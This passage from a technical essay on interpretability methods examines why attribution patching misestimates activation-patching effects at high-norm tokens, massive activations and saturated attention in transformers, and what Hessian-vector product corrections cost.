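Patching experiments often compare an image with an edited copy. The copy probably keeps more outliers in the same positions than an unrelated image would, but a local edit could still move one. Lu and colleagues masked the most prominent massive token in CLIP ViT-L/14 from layer 9 onwards and reran the next few layers. Another image patch became massive in its place, and when they masked that one too, a third became massive. The order in which patches became massive was roughly consistent.

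A patch at one position may therefore create or remove a long vector at another. The single-site expansion still applies, because the patch causes the second change. But relative patch size measures only the change at the patched position, so it does not show a large change elsewhere.

The neurons that *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* linked to high-norm tokens also control where these tokens appear. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 were consistently very active at high-norm patches. When the researchers copied the highest activations of such neurons into a chosen patch and set the same neurons to zero everywhere else, the high-norm token appeared at that patch. The same activations in randomly chosen neurons had little effect, so the location depends on both which neurons are active and how active they are.

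Registers remove most of this problem because the long vectors move to tokens with fixed positions. Some newer models include registers from the start. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, has learned registers. But researchers studying older encoders, such as the CLIP model inside LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, still have to expect high-norm positions to vary between images.

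The same situation can arise in language models. Llama 2 7B has massive activations at the first full stop or line break as well as at the start token. If that full stop is the eighth token in one prompt and the tenth in the other, each of those positions has a long vector in only one of the two runs.

Whether a token has a long vector can also depend on the tokens before it. In one example from Mistral-7B, Oh and colleagues found massive activations at the first full stop but not at the first word. When they added the special start token at the beginning, the massive activations moved from the full stop to the start token. When they inserted the start token after the full stop instead, both tokens had massive activations. Two prompts with the same words can therefore have different high-norm positions if only one includes the start token.

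### Zeros and means

Zero ablation makes the patch as long as the vector itself. The relative patch size is therefore exactly 1 at every position, even though the patch at a high-norm position may be a hundred times as long as the patch at an ordinary token.

Mean ablation makes a much smaller patch if the mean is taken at the same position and the high-norm vector always appears there. For the start token in Llama 2 7B, the typical distance from the mean is about 167, a relative size of 0.06. In Llama 2 13B, the distance is about 53, a relative size of 0.04.

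Sun and colleagues ablated the massive activations, which make up nearly the entire norm, and measured perplexity, or how badly the model predicts text. In Llama 2 13B, replacing the activations with zeros raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, while replacing them with their means left it at 4.88.

They found the same pattern in CLIP ViT-L, where substituting the means had a negligible effect on accuracy and substituting zeros caused a significant drop. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* likewise found that OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 lost about 20 percent of its ImageNet performance when the neurons behind the outliers were set to zero.

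These results concern the true effects of the ablations, not the accuracy of the gradient estimate.

If a sequence of 4,096 tokens has one massive value of 2,557 in a channel, that channel's average over all positions is only about 0.6. Replacing the start token's activation with this average is therefore almost the same as replacing it with zeros.

Replacing an outlier with the mean vector at its position is also a large patch when outliers appear at different positions in different images. Suppose again that outliers have a norm of 500, all in the same direction, and that ordinary vectors have a norm of 50 and almost no component in that direction. If a position is high-norm in 2.37 percent of images, its mean vector has a component of only about 12 in the outlier direction. Replacing an outlier with this mean gives a relative patch size of about 0.98, almost the same as replacing it with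 zeros.

At a position that is high-norm in 20 percent of images, the mean has 100 units in the outlier direction. This reduces the patch's relative size to about 0.8 for an outlier, but it makes the patch larger for an ordinary vector. That patch is at least 100 long, which is a relative size of 2 or more. Mean ablation can therefore produce a large patch even where the image under study has no outlier.

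### One component's output

Patching a single attention head changes only what that head adds to the residual stream. In the middle layers of the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied, each block's contribution to the massive channels is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the values already there. At that ratio, a whole attention block of 32 heads in Llama 2 7B would add about 3 to 26 to a value of 2,557.

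As a made-up example, suppose replacing a head's output changes the residual stream by a vector of length 2. At an ordinary token with a norm of 20, the relative patch size is 0.1. At the start token, with a norm of 2,970, it is about 0.0007. By this measure, a high norm makes the patch safer, because the same change is a much smaller fraction of the residual stream vector.

The exceptions are in the layers that create or cancel the massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 produces nearly all of the norm of the start token's vector, so zero-ablating that MLP's output gives a relative patch size of about 1. In Llama 2 13B, the attention block in the last layer helps to cancel the massive activations, so some of its heads may also have very large outputs at the start token.

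Patches to single neurons are usually small relative to the residual stream, but not when the neurons create massive activations. Oh and colleagues found that the massive activations in Llama 3 8B originate in a few hidden neurons of the MLP in layer 2. When they zeroed the weights that feed the five most active of these neurons, about 0.0005 percent of the model's parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.75 to 104.57, and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 73.0 to 39.4 percent.

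## How normalisation and attention bend the response

Transformers normalise each residual-stream vector before it enters a block, so the block receives the vector's direction but not its length. A patch's effect at this step therefore depends on how far it turns the vector. Attention is also nonlinear, because its weights level off near zero and one and it multiplies quantities that a single patch can change together.

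### The derivatives of normalisation

Most recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root-mean-square size of its entries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues write it as

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x/‖x‖,

where x is the residual-stream vector at one position and d is the number of channels. The output always has length √d. In a model with 4,096 channels this is 64, so no entry of the output can exceed 64, even if the input has an entry in the thousands.

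The formula omits a learned scale for each channel and a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) includes the scale in its derivation, but the scale is the same for every input and does not change how the derivatives depend on ‖x‖. GPT-2 and most vision transformers use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the entries. The same results then hold for the mean-subtracted vector.

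To find the first derivative, split the patch δ into a part parallel to x and a part perpendicular to it, δ⊥. The quotient rule gives the first-order change in the output as

√d · (δ/‖x‖ − x(x · δ)/‖x‖³) = √d · δ⊥/‖x‖.

Normalisation removes the part of the patch δ parallel to x, because at first order that part changes only the length of x. The perpendicular part, δ⊥, rotates x, and the same δ⊥ rotates a vector of length 1,000 a hundred times less than one of length 10. The first derivative therefore scales as 1/‖x‖.

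For the second derivative, let r be the relative patch size, ‖δ‖/‖x‖, and θ the angle between x and δ. Let u and w be vectors of length 1 in the directions of x and δ⊥. The output after the patch, divided by √d, is

u + r sin θ · w − r²(½ sin² θ · u + sin θ cos θ · w) + …

The quadratic term contains r², so for a given patch the second derivative scales as 1/‖x‖². The quadratic term's length is between r/2 and r times that of the first-order term, so it is at most 1 percent as large when the relative patch size r is 0.01 and at least five times as large when r is 10. Zhang and Wang apply the same kind of ratio to the metric as a whole and call it a reliability score.

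The exact output also depends only on r and the directions of x and δ, so making both vectors a hundred times longer changes nothing after normalisation. The error at this step therefore depends on the patch's relative size, not its absolute size.

The same scaling holds for a metric M that depends on x through a single normalisation. By the chain rule, the curvature along the patch, δᵀHδ, is the sum of two terms. The first is the curvature of M with respect to the normalised vector, applied twice to that vector's first-order change, which gives two factors of 1/‖x‖. The second is the gradient of M with respect to the normalised vector times the second derivative above, which also scales as 1/‖x‖².

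In a full transformer, x passes through many normalisations, and other blocks add to it between them. At a start token in the middle layers, these additions are so small compared with x that the scaling should hold approximately. The scaling may break down near the end of the network, where late blocks cancel the massive activations. If these blocks cancel most of x but only some of the patch, the rest of the patch becomes a much larger fraction of the vector.

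General bounds on these derivatives are of little help when one token is much longer than the others. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) bounds the first derivative of LayerNorm for a whole sequence by

1/σ + ‖X‖²/(√d · σ³),

where X is the matrix of all token vectors and σ is the smallest standard deviation of any token's entries. Suppose that the longest token has a norm of 2,970, as estimated for the start token in Llama 2 7B, and that ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 4,096 channels, the bound is at least 17 million. The actual value, ignoring the learned scale, is 5, because LayerNorm treats each position separately. The bound combines the longest vector in the sequence with the smallest standard deviation, although these belong to different tokens.

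### Where the Taylor series stops converging

One might hope to fix a poor estimate by adding more terms of the expansion. Normalisation limits how far this can work. Along the path x + tδ, the output contains one over the square root of

‖x + tδ‖² = ‖x‖² + 2t‖x‖‖δ‖ cos θ + t²‖δ‖².

A Taylor series converges only up to the distance of the nearest point where the function breaks down, and this includes points where t is a complex number. The expression above equals zero at

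t = (‖x‖/‖δ‖)(−cos θ ± i sin θ).

Both roots are at a distance of ‖x‖/‖δ‖ from t = 0, whatever the angle between x and δ, and this distance is the radius of convergence. The full patch is at t = 1, so the series fails there once the relative patch size, ‖δ‖/‖x‖, exceeds 1. The only exceptions are patches exactly parallel to x, which don't change the vector's direction unless they shrink it to zero or reverse it.

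When an outlier replaces an ordinary vector in DINOv2 ViT-g, the relative patch size is about 10, so the series stops converging after the first tenth of the path. For two unrelated start tokens in Llama 2 7B, the relative size is about 0.08, and the series would converge for a patch twelve times as long. Convergence means only that the error disappears as terms are added, so an estimate from the first one or two terms may still be far off.

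Patches at ordinary positions can exceed the limit too. The difference between two vectors of equal length is longer than either vector when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees. Replacing the whole residual stream at an ordinary token may therefore produce a patch outside the radius of convergence, even if neither vector has a high norm.

### A two-dimensional example

The following toy calculation has two channels, and the output is x/‖x‖. The vectors (0, 1) and (100, 0) are at right angles, and the second is a hundred times as long as the first. The second-order estimate is the sum of the first two terms.

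| Patch | Output coordinate | True change | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) to (100, 0) | First | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| (0, 1) to (100, 0) | Second | −1 | 0 | −5,000 |
| (100, 0) to (0, 1) | First | −1 | 0 | −0.00005 |
| (100, 0) to (0, 1) | Second | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The output turns by 90 degrees in both directions. Starting from the short vector, a tiny step towards (100, 0) turns the output quickly, and the gradient estimate extrapolates this initial rate over the whole patch. But the output's first coordinate can change by at most 1, so it levels off almost immediately. Adding the second-order term doubles the estimate, and adding the third-order term brings it to about −500,000.

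Estimates that start from the long vector are far too small, because the vector has to lose nearly all of its length before its direction changes much. The second coordinate of the output is only 0.01 halfway along the path and 0.09 nine tenths of the way along. It then rises to 0.70 at t = 0.99 and to 1 at the end. Each of the first few terms of the series adds about 0.01, so the sum needs around 110 terms to reach 1.

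Darcet and colleagues found a tenfold difference in norms between outlier and ordinary tokens in DINOv2 ViT-g. With that difference, the first-order estimate for the coordinate that rises from 0 to 1 is 10 when the path starts from the ordinary vector and 0.1 when it starts from the outlier. The actual change is 1, so the estimate is ten times too large in one direction of patching and ten times too small in the other.

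The effect of a patch depends on the angle between the original and replacement vectors as well as their lengths. Suppose the two high-norm tokens in Llama 2 7B have lengths of 3,040 and 930 and point in exactly the same direction. Replacing the shorter with the longer gives a relative patch size of 2.3, but the normalised output does not change, and the gradient estimate at this step is correctly zero.

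### Setting massive activations to zero

A patch that shrinks a vector towards zero keeps its direction, so the normalised output stays the same until the vector is almost gone. Every derivative at the start of the path is therefore close to zero. The stabilising constant determines when the output collapses. In a model with 4,096 channels and a constant of 0.00001, a vector of length 2,970 can lose 99.996 percent of its length before the output's length halves.

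The best-known experiment of this kind, from 2024, differs slightly because it removed only the massive activations and kept the other channels. Sun and colleagues set these values, at most four in Llama 2 7B, to zero at layer 2, where they first appear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, which is no better than guessing. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did not reduce performance.

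The start token in this experiment resembles the long vector in the two-dimensional example. Its massive channels have a combined length of about 2,970, compared with perhaps 13 for the other 4,094 channels. As the massive values shrink, the vector turns by about 5 degrees over the first 95 percent of the path and by more than 60 degrees in the last 1 percent. Normalisation then stretches what is left to full length, so the block receives a completely different vector.

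As a fraction of the output's length, the massive channels fall from almost 1 to 0, but the gradient estimate predicts a fall of only about 0.00002. The other channels rise from 0.004 to 1, but the gradient estimate predicts a rise of only 0.004. Sun and colleagues did not compute gradient estimates, but these figures suggest that attribution patching would have greatly underestimated the damage.

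Some models depend less on their massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeated the zeroing on a wider range of models and found that it did little or no damage to some, including most of those without gated linear units, which multiply two signals together in the MLP. The damage was moderate in Falcon-7B and very small in Falcon-2-11B. It tended to be worse in models whose massive activations appear and disappear abruptly, such as Llama 2 7B, but there were exceptions, and the study found no reliable way to predict it. In a model like Falcon-2-11B, a gradient estimate close to zero could be roughly right for the same patch, even though normalisation turns the vector just as sharply.

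### Patches to one head, and patches before the vector becomes long

Patching a single attention head usually changes a long vector by a tiny fraction of its length, so normalisation is almost linear for a change that small. In the made-up example of a head patch of length 2, the quadratic term of the normalisation step is less than 0.1 percent of the first-order term at the start token, and 5 to 10 percent at an ordinary token.

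The change that reaches the next block is also about 150 times smaller at the start token. The later steps are usually close to linear for small input changes too, though this isn't guaranteed. So a long vector reduces the effect of a small patch and, at this step, makes that effect easier to estimate.

Patches applied before the long vector forms behave differently. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the MLP that creates the massive activations acts roughly as a quadratic function for the tokens that receive them. Each massive channel gets a value close to λp², where λ is a large constant and p measures how well the normalised input aligns with a particular direction. The function is quadratic because the MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input, and its activation function leaves values almost unchanged for these tokens.

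Suppose a patch lowers p from 0.9 to 0.1, in units where λ = 1. The value falls by 0.80, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 1.44. If the patch instead raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the value rises by 0.80, but the estimate is a rise of only 0.16. Adding the second-order term corrects both estimates exactly, because a quadratic function has no higher-order terms. The correction stops being exact once the next block normalises the result, because normalisation rescales even a vector that has become a hundred times longer to the standard length.

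### Saturated attention

An attention head gives each pair of positions a score, which is the dot product of the receiving position's query vector and the sending position's key vector, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores into weights. If only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a logistic function, as Kramár and colleagues point out. When a position has weight α, the slope of that weight with respect to its own score is

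α(1 − α).

The slope of the attention weight with respect to its score is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 and only 0.0099 when the weight is 0.99. If a patch to a sink lowers its score by 6 from a starting weight of 0.99, the weight falls to about 0.20, a drop of 0.79. The gradient estimate is a drop of 0.06, and adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 0.23. The same problem arises for a token with almost no weight, whose score can rise a long way before the weight changes much.

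An attention sink can form without extreme scores. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. This difference was enough to give those tokens most of the attention weight.

Patching the start token's key can also change the attention weights in thousands of softmax rows at once, because every later position in a language model can attend to that token. Some of these rows may be saturated and others not. The error in M combines the errors from all of them, which may partly cancel.

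Kramár and colleagues found signs of this problem in the language model Pythia-12B. They compared each component's rank by true effect with its rank by gradient estimate. Many of the components that the estimate ranked far too low were queries and keys, and patching these often caused large changes in attention weights. Recomputing the softmax exactly, as their AtP* method does, removed many of these errors. They did not report separate results for attention sinks.

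Indirect evidence also comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a related method that divides a model's output score among its inputs by working backwards through the network. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of LRP in BERT, an older language model. One version propagates relevance through a linear approximation of the softmax, while the other treats the attention weights as constants and follows only the values. The paper evaluates both by their correlation with the exact effect of masking each word.

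On film-review sentences, skipping the softmax raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.52, with most of the improvement coming from the middle and later layers. On longer film reviews, the correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.26. You et al. suggest that words in longer texts may be more closely related, which would make their separate effects harder to estimate. The improvement on sentences is consistent with a large softmax error, but the propagation rules differ from a plain gradient, so the figures do not apply to attribution patching.

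### Products of queries, keys and values

Attention would be nonlinear even without softmax. If a patch changes the query q by δq and the key k by δk, their dot product changes by

q · δk + k · δq + δq · δk.

The gradient estimate includes the first two terms but omits the third. This omission matters even for a patch at a single position, because the position can attend to itself, and its query and key both come from the patched vector. When a patch changes two positions, the third term also appears in the score between them and is one of the interactions that single-site estimates omit.

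The head computes another product after the softmax, when it multiplies each attention weight by the value vector at that position. Sinks tend to have large weights and small values, so replacing one with an ordinary token may change both a great deal. In a made-up example, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.01 while the value rises from 0.1 to 1. The token's contribution to the head's output then falls from 0.08 to 0.01, a change of −0.07.

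A first-order estimate adds the effects of the two changes separately:

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.1 × −0.79) ≈ 0.64.

The estimate has the wrong sign and is about nine times too large. It multiplies the new, larger value by the old, larger weight, a combination that occurs in neither run. It omits the product of the two changes, −0.79 × 0.9 ≈ −0.71, which accounts for the whole difference, so a second-order correction would make it exact here. In a real model, the weight and the value do not change linearly with the patch, because both depend on it through normalisation, and the weight also through softmax.

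### When another token takes over

A large patch can also change which tokens have high norms. In the masking experiment on CLIP ViT-L/14, as Lu and colleagues removed the massive tokens, other image patches became massive in turn. They call these replacements artifact tokens, and their norms are not extreme while the original massive tokens are present.

Lu and colleagues explain this by mutual suppression between tokens. In layers 9 and 10, a token with slightly larger activations than the others slows their growth by using attention to add vectors that point against their own. The MLPs amplify the difference. By layers 11 and 12, a few tokens have outgrown the rest. From layer 13 onwards, they stay large and the suppression stops.

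Masking has a different effect in the final layers. When Lu and colleagues replaced massive and artifact tokens there with nearby ordinary ones, no new massive tokens appeared. The model also ranked the matching image first for 37.47 percent of captions in a standard test, up from 35.33 percent.

In the earlier layers, this kind of competition between tokens probably produces a flat response followed by a jump. The leading token stays ahead after a small reduction in its activations, but a large reduction lets another token replace it. The gradient describes only the effect of the small reduction. If the new leading token has the same effect as the old one, the exact effect of removing the old token may be small, and an estimate that ignores the replacement could overstate it.

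Lu and colleagues did not test this. Masking prevents other tokens from attending to a position over several layers, whereas patching replaces the position's vector once and lets the model continue. A patch that leaves the token's direction unchanged might not trigger a takeover.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If normalisation caused most of the error in attribution patching, removing it should greatly improve the estimates. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation that each LayerNorm divides by with a fixed number, which makes the step linear. They removed the LayerNorms one at a time, training the model briefly after each removal, because removing them all at once would have ruined the model.

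The finished model was only slightly worse at predicting text. Its loss on a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, was 2.876, compared with 2.790 for the original model. As a control, Baroni and colleagues trained a copy for the same 300 steps without removing anything, and its loss was 2.811.

They then ran activation patching and attribution patching on all three models, using 480 prompts for a name task like Nanda's. They patched the whole residual stream before each layer, at every position, a setting in which the gradient estimate is known to be poor. For each layer, they added up the absolute errors over all positions and subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the total for the control. A positive score would mean that removing LayerNorm had reduced the error.

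The score averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the estimates were no better without LayerNorm, and the slight worsening was well within the variation between layers. Baroni and colleagues had expected an improvement and concluded that other nonlinear parts of the transformer probably caused the errors. Consistent with this, *Activation Plateaus* found almost identical response curves in GPT-2 Large with and without layer normalisation.

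The same models gave a very different result for direct logit attribution, which estimates a component's contribution to the logits, excluding its effects through other components. This method treats the divisor in the final LayerNorm as fixed. For the attention heads of the original GPT-2 Small, its average error was 49 percent of the average true effect. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero because the remaining step is linear.

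The 49 percent figure overstates the gradient's error at the same step. Suppose a head's output points in the same direction as the residual stream and makes up half its length. Removing it does not change the normalised output, and the gradient is correctly zero. Direct logit attribution attributes half the output to the head because it holds the normalisation divisor fixed.

LayerNorm causes error in attribution patching when a patch turns the residual stream vector as well as rescaling it, and the error becomes severe when the patch is large relative to that vector. Baroni and colleagues describe LayerNorm as a source of error because its derivatives vanish when the patch lines up with the residual stream. In that case, though, the true change at this step is also zero, unless the patch shrinks the vector to zero or reverses it.

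The experiment provides little evidence about high-norm positions. The prompts in each pair differed in their names, so the first token was probably the same in both runs, which would make the patch there zero. Removing LayerNorm also changed the norms. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm rises from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3 of the original model but stays between about 300 and 500 in the version without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the model learned to even out its norms once LayerNorm no longer did so, and an extra training objective encouraged this.

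Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium left many of the attention sinks in place. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 percent of their attention was 55.3 percent in the original model and 45.3 percent in the version without LayerNorm. Saturated attention can therefore still cause errors in a model that has neither normalisation nor an unusually long vector at its first token.

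## Measuring curvature without building the Hessian

The quadratic part of the error, ½δᵀHδ, depends on the Hessian H only through the product Hδ, which software can compute without forming H. This product is a vector the same size as the activation, whereas H is much larger. For one position in a model with 4,096 channels, H has about 16.8 million entries and takes 4,096 extra backward passes to compute, one per row. For all 2,304 visual tokens in a layer, it would have about 89 trillion entries and fill about 356 terabytes in 32-bit numbers.

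### Differentiating the gradient

The method goes back to a 1994 paper by Barak Pearlmutter. Zhang and Wang apply it to a patch as follows.

1. Run the model and compute the gradient g = ∇M(a) with a backward pass. Keep the computation graph, which is the software's record of the operations that produced g.
2. Take the dot product g · δ. This is the attribution patching estimate.
3. Differentiate g · δ with respect to a in a second backward pass. The result is Hδ, the Hessian-vector product.
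4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ to get δᵀHδ.

The third step works because each entry of g is a first derivative of M, so differentiating that entry gives one row of H. Differentiating the dot product of g and δ therefore gives the sum of these rows, weighted by the entries of δ, without computing each row separately.

For example, let M(x, y) = x²y, with the expansion point at (1, 2) and a patch δ = (1, 1). The gradient g is (2xy, x²), which equals (4, 1) here, so the attribution patching estimate is 5. With δ fixed, g · δ is 2xy + x². Its gradient is (2y + 2x, 2x), which equals (6, 2) at the expansion point. This is Hδ, so δᵀHδ is 8. Adding half of this to the estimate gives 9. The true effect is 10, which leaves a remainder of 1.

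The patch δ has to stay constant in the third step. If a program computes δ as a′ − a and leaves a in the computation graph, the software also differentiates δ and returns Hδ − g instead of Hδ. In the toy example, the result would be (2, 1), which gives a curvature of 3 instead of 8.

The software must also support second derivatives for every operation between the patched site and the metric. It usually treats the second derivative of a ReLU as zero everywhere, so the Hessian-vector product omits the effect of any kinks the patch may cross.

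### Time and memory

Zhang and Wang count one forward pass and two backward passes, which together take about three times the compute of a single backward pass. On one GPU, adding the correction to attribution patching raised the time per prompt by a factor of 2.8 to 2.9, from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds in GPT-2 Small, from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds in Pythia-410M, and from 3.1 to 8.9 seconds in Pythia-2.8B.

Their timings for a related task, scoring the connections between components, are harder to interpret. In GPT-2, one product per example took 5.8 seconds in total, while a version with five products took 4.5 seconds. Five products should not be faster than one, so these times probably include a lot of other work.

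Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes roughly four forward passes. If that count applies to these timings, the Hessian-vector product adds the equivalent of about seven more. An exact patch at one position takes a single forward pass, so the product saves time only if it covers more than about seven positions.

Zhang and colleagues measured a larger gap in the 8-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B, where 1,600 exact patches took 14 seconds and 400 Hessian-vector products took 52 seconds. One product therefore took about as long as 15 exact patches. The exact patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time, which probably explains part of the difference.

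The product also needs more memory. An ordinary backward pass discards each stored value after using it, but a second backward pass needs those values again, along with intermediate results from the first. Zhang and Wang give no memory figures, but they report that none of their experiments, which used short prompts, needed more than one GPU.

An image with thousands of tokens needs more memory. If a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer processes 2,304 visual tokens, its attention weights alone number about 5.4 billion and take up 22 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Some software recomputes these weights instead of storing them, but this helps only if the software can also differentiate its own backward pass. Patches in late layers need less memory because the graph only has to cover the layers after the patch.

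### Finite differences of gradients

One can avoid the second-order graph by computing the gradient at two nearby points and taking the difference:

Hδ ≈ [∇M(a + εδ) − ∇M(a)]/ε,

where ε is a small fraction of the patch. This takes one more ordinary forward and backward pass, and no more memory than attribution patching. Stepping in both directions, to a + εδ and a − εδ, and dividing by 2ε is more accurate but takes another forward and backward pass.

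If ε is too large, the result averages the curvature over part of the path. In the earlier logistic example, with a patch of 10 from a = 1, the curvature along the patch is −9.09. A step of one hundredth of the patch gives −9.24, but a step of the whole patch gives −1.97.

If ε is too small, rounding errors dominate the result, and at high-norm positions this starts at a larger ε. Many large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 16 between 2,048 and 4,096. The largest activation of the start token in Llama 2 7B averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. If a patch changes it by 141 and ε is 0.01, the activation should move by 1.4, but a value already stored in bfloat16 does not move. The finite difference then omits the channel that changes most. 32-bit numbers avoid this problem because their spacing at this size is only about 0.0002.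 The exact product doesn't need a small step, although Zhang and Wang still keep its gradients in 32-bit precision.

The finite-difference version reportedly failed on the Pythia-410M name task but worked where patches were small. The exact quadratic correction also failed on that task, so the failure may have little to do with finite differences.

### One product for many positions

Attribution patching is cheap because a single gradient serves every position. It is tempting to use the Hessian-vector product in the same way, by stacking the patches for all positions into one long δ, computing Hδ once, and reading off the part that belongs to each position. At position i, this gives

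δᵢᵀ(Hδ)ᵢ = δᵢᵀ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ = δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

When a researcher patches position i alone, only the first term on the right, the isolated curvature, applies. The other terms are interactions with patches at other positions.

The smallest example has two positions with one channel each, and

H = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], δ = (1, 1).

This is the Hessian of M = xy, the earlier example in which two sites start at zero and have an effect only together. Both diagonal entries are 0, so both isolated curvatures are 0. But Hδ is (1, 1), so the joint reading at each position is 1. Using the joint readings would wrongly add a correction of ½ to each position.

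The joint readings are correct for a different experiment, in which both positions are changed together. They add up to 2, and half of that is 1, the exact effect of the joint change. Each interaction appears in the readings of both positions involved, so halving the sum counts it once.

Interactions between positions can also cancel curvature in Hδ. For M = ½(x − y)², the Hessian is [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. With both positions at zero and the same patch as before, each isolated curvature is 1, but Hδ is (0, 0). The gradient estimate for each position is 0 and its true effect is ½, yet a correction based on Hδ would be zero.

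High-norm positions can distort the readings everywhere else in the image. In the earlier calculation for two unrelated images, about 107 of 2,304 positions were high-norm in only one of them. The patches at these positions are around 500 long, while the patch between two ordinary vectors of norm 50 at right angles is only about 71 long. An ordinary position with little curvature of its own may have a large joint reading, because that reading includes interactions with 107 patches that are each about seven times as long as its own.

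Setting every other patch to zero before step 2 gives the isolated curvature at position i. All positions can share the first backward pass and its graph, but each needs its own second backward pass. By Nanda's estimate, a backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so measuring the isolated curvature at a position takes longer than patching it exactly. The exact patch also gives the whole error, not just the quadratic part that the curvature gives.

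Timings from Zhang and colleagues support this. In Google's Gemma-2-9B language model, correcting 256 neurons in one layer with Hessian-vector products took about 19 seconds. Patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer exactly took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. Per neuron, the Hessian-vector products were roughly 8 to 20 times slower than exact patching.

### Which curvature Zhang and Wang measured

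Zhang and Wang define their correction with the isolated term, ½δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ, and note that patching several components together would add interactions. However, an appendix describes a computation that does not match this definition. One product covers all components at once, and each component's correction is a "coordinate projection" of the result. Taken literally, these are joint readings. But the paper also reports "exact isolated-edge" scores for a benchmark on connections between components, which implies separate products.

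The running times do not show whether the correction uses a single joint product. On Pythia-410M, the time for all components rose from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, which is consistent with one joint product. But on the largest models the correction took up to 28.7 GPU-hours, with at most 200 prompts per task. That is more than eight GPU-minutes per prompt, far longer than one product should take, although the total may include other work.

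The correction reduced the typical error for attention heads by 72 to 90 percent, measured against exact patches of one head at a time. This suggests either that most of the results use isolated terms or that the interactions were small, because joint readings with large interactions would be unlikely to be this accurate.

Anyone who reuses the method can test their code on M = xy. They can also change the patch at one position and check the reading for another, which will stay the same if it is isolated.

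### Random signs

A randomised method can estimate the isolated curvatures of many positions from joint products. Zhang and colleagues use it with attention heads, following a 2007 paper by Bekas, Kokiopoulou and Saad. Write Gᵢⱼ = δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, so that Gᵢᵢ is the isolated curvature at position i and the other entries are interactions. Before computing the product, multiply each position's patch by a random sign zᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then multiply the reading at position i by the same sign:

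zᵢ(Gz)ᵢ = Gᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Gᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ.

The isolated curvature keeps its value because zᵢ² is always 1. Each interaction gets a random sign that averages to zero, so the expected value of the reading is Gᵢᵢ. If dᵢ is the average over R independent sets of signs, its variance is

Var(dᵢ) = (1/R) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Gᵢⱼ².

For M = xy with a patch of (1, 1), each reading is either +1 or −1. The average approaches the correct value of 0, but every reading is off by 1.

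Zhang and colleagues tested the variance formula on ten prompts with 41 combinations of head count and sign-set count. The ratio of observed to predicted squared error had a median of 1.003 and ranged from 0.945 to 1.042.

The number of products the method needs depends on the size of the interactions. Let κ = √(Σⱼ≠ᵢ Gᵢⱼ²) / |Gᵢᵢ|, where the sum runs over all other positions j. With R products, the relative error of the estimate is typically κ/√R. On a name task in Qwen3-8B, the median κ rose from 5.8 for 32 heads to 77.2 for all 1,152 heads.

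With κ at 77.2, an error of 10 percent would take almost 600,000 random-sign products. Computing all 1,152 isolated curvatures separately would take only 1,152 products and involve no sampling error. With the same number of random-sign products, the typical error would still be 2.3 times the curvature. For the set of 32 heads, 32 random-sign products would leave an error about as large as the curvature.

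For a single image with 2,304 visual tokens, random signs could reach an error of 10 percent with fewer products than separate measurement only if κ were below 4.8, which is lower than the median for just 32 heads in Qwen3-8B. Interactions between visual tokens may be weaker than those between attention heads, so one would have to measure κ for the tokens directly.

High-norm positions increase the variance further because each interaction enters the formula squared. If interactions are equally strong per unit of patch length, then with the earlier patch lengths of 500 and 71, the 107 high-norm patches contribute about 71 percent of the variance at an ordinary position. Setting these patches to zero in the shared products would remove this part, but the 107 positions would then need separate products or exact patches.

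The noise also doesn't average out well across positions. The errors at positions i and k have covariance Gᵢₖ²/R, which is never negative, so positions that interact tend to have errors in the same direction. Averaging across prompts works better because each prompt gets new signs. Zhang and colleagues average the estimator this way, using eight products on each of 50 prompts, to estimate each head's typical curvature. Even a perfect estimate of Gᵢᵢ would describe only the curvature at the expansion point and would leave the remainder unknown.

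### The curvature of one neuron

The curvature at the patched component alone takes almost no time to compute, but it is a poor substitute for the full second derivative. For an MLP neuron that applies an activation function f to its input z, this local curvature is f″(z). Zhang and Wang compared it with the full second derivative of M with respect to z in three model families. The two differed in size by a factor of 2 to 66, and their correlation was 0.04. Using ½f″(z)δ² as a correction gave an error of more than 750 percent, much worse than using no correction.

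The chain rule explains why f″ is a poor substitute. Let m′ and m″ be the first and second derivatives of M with respect to the neuron's output. Then

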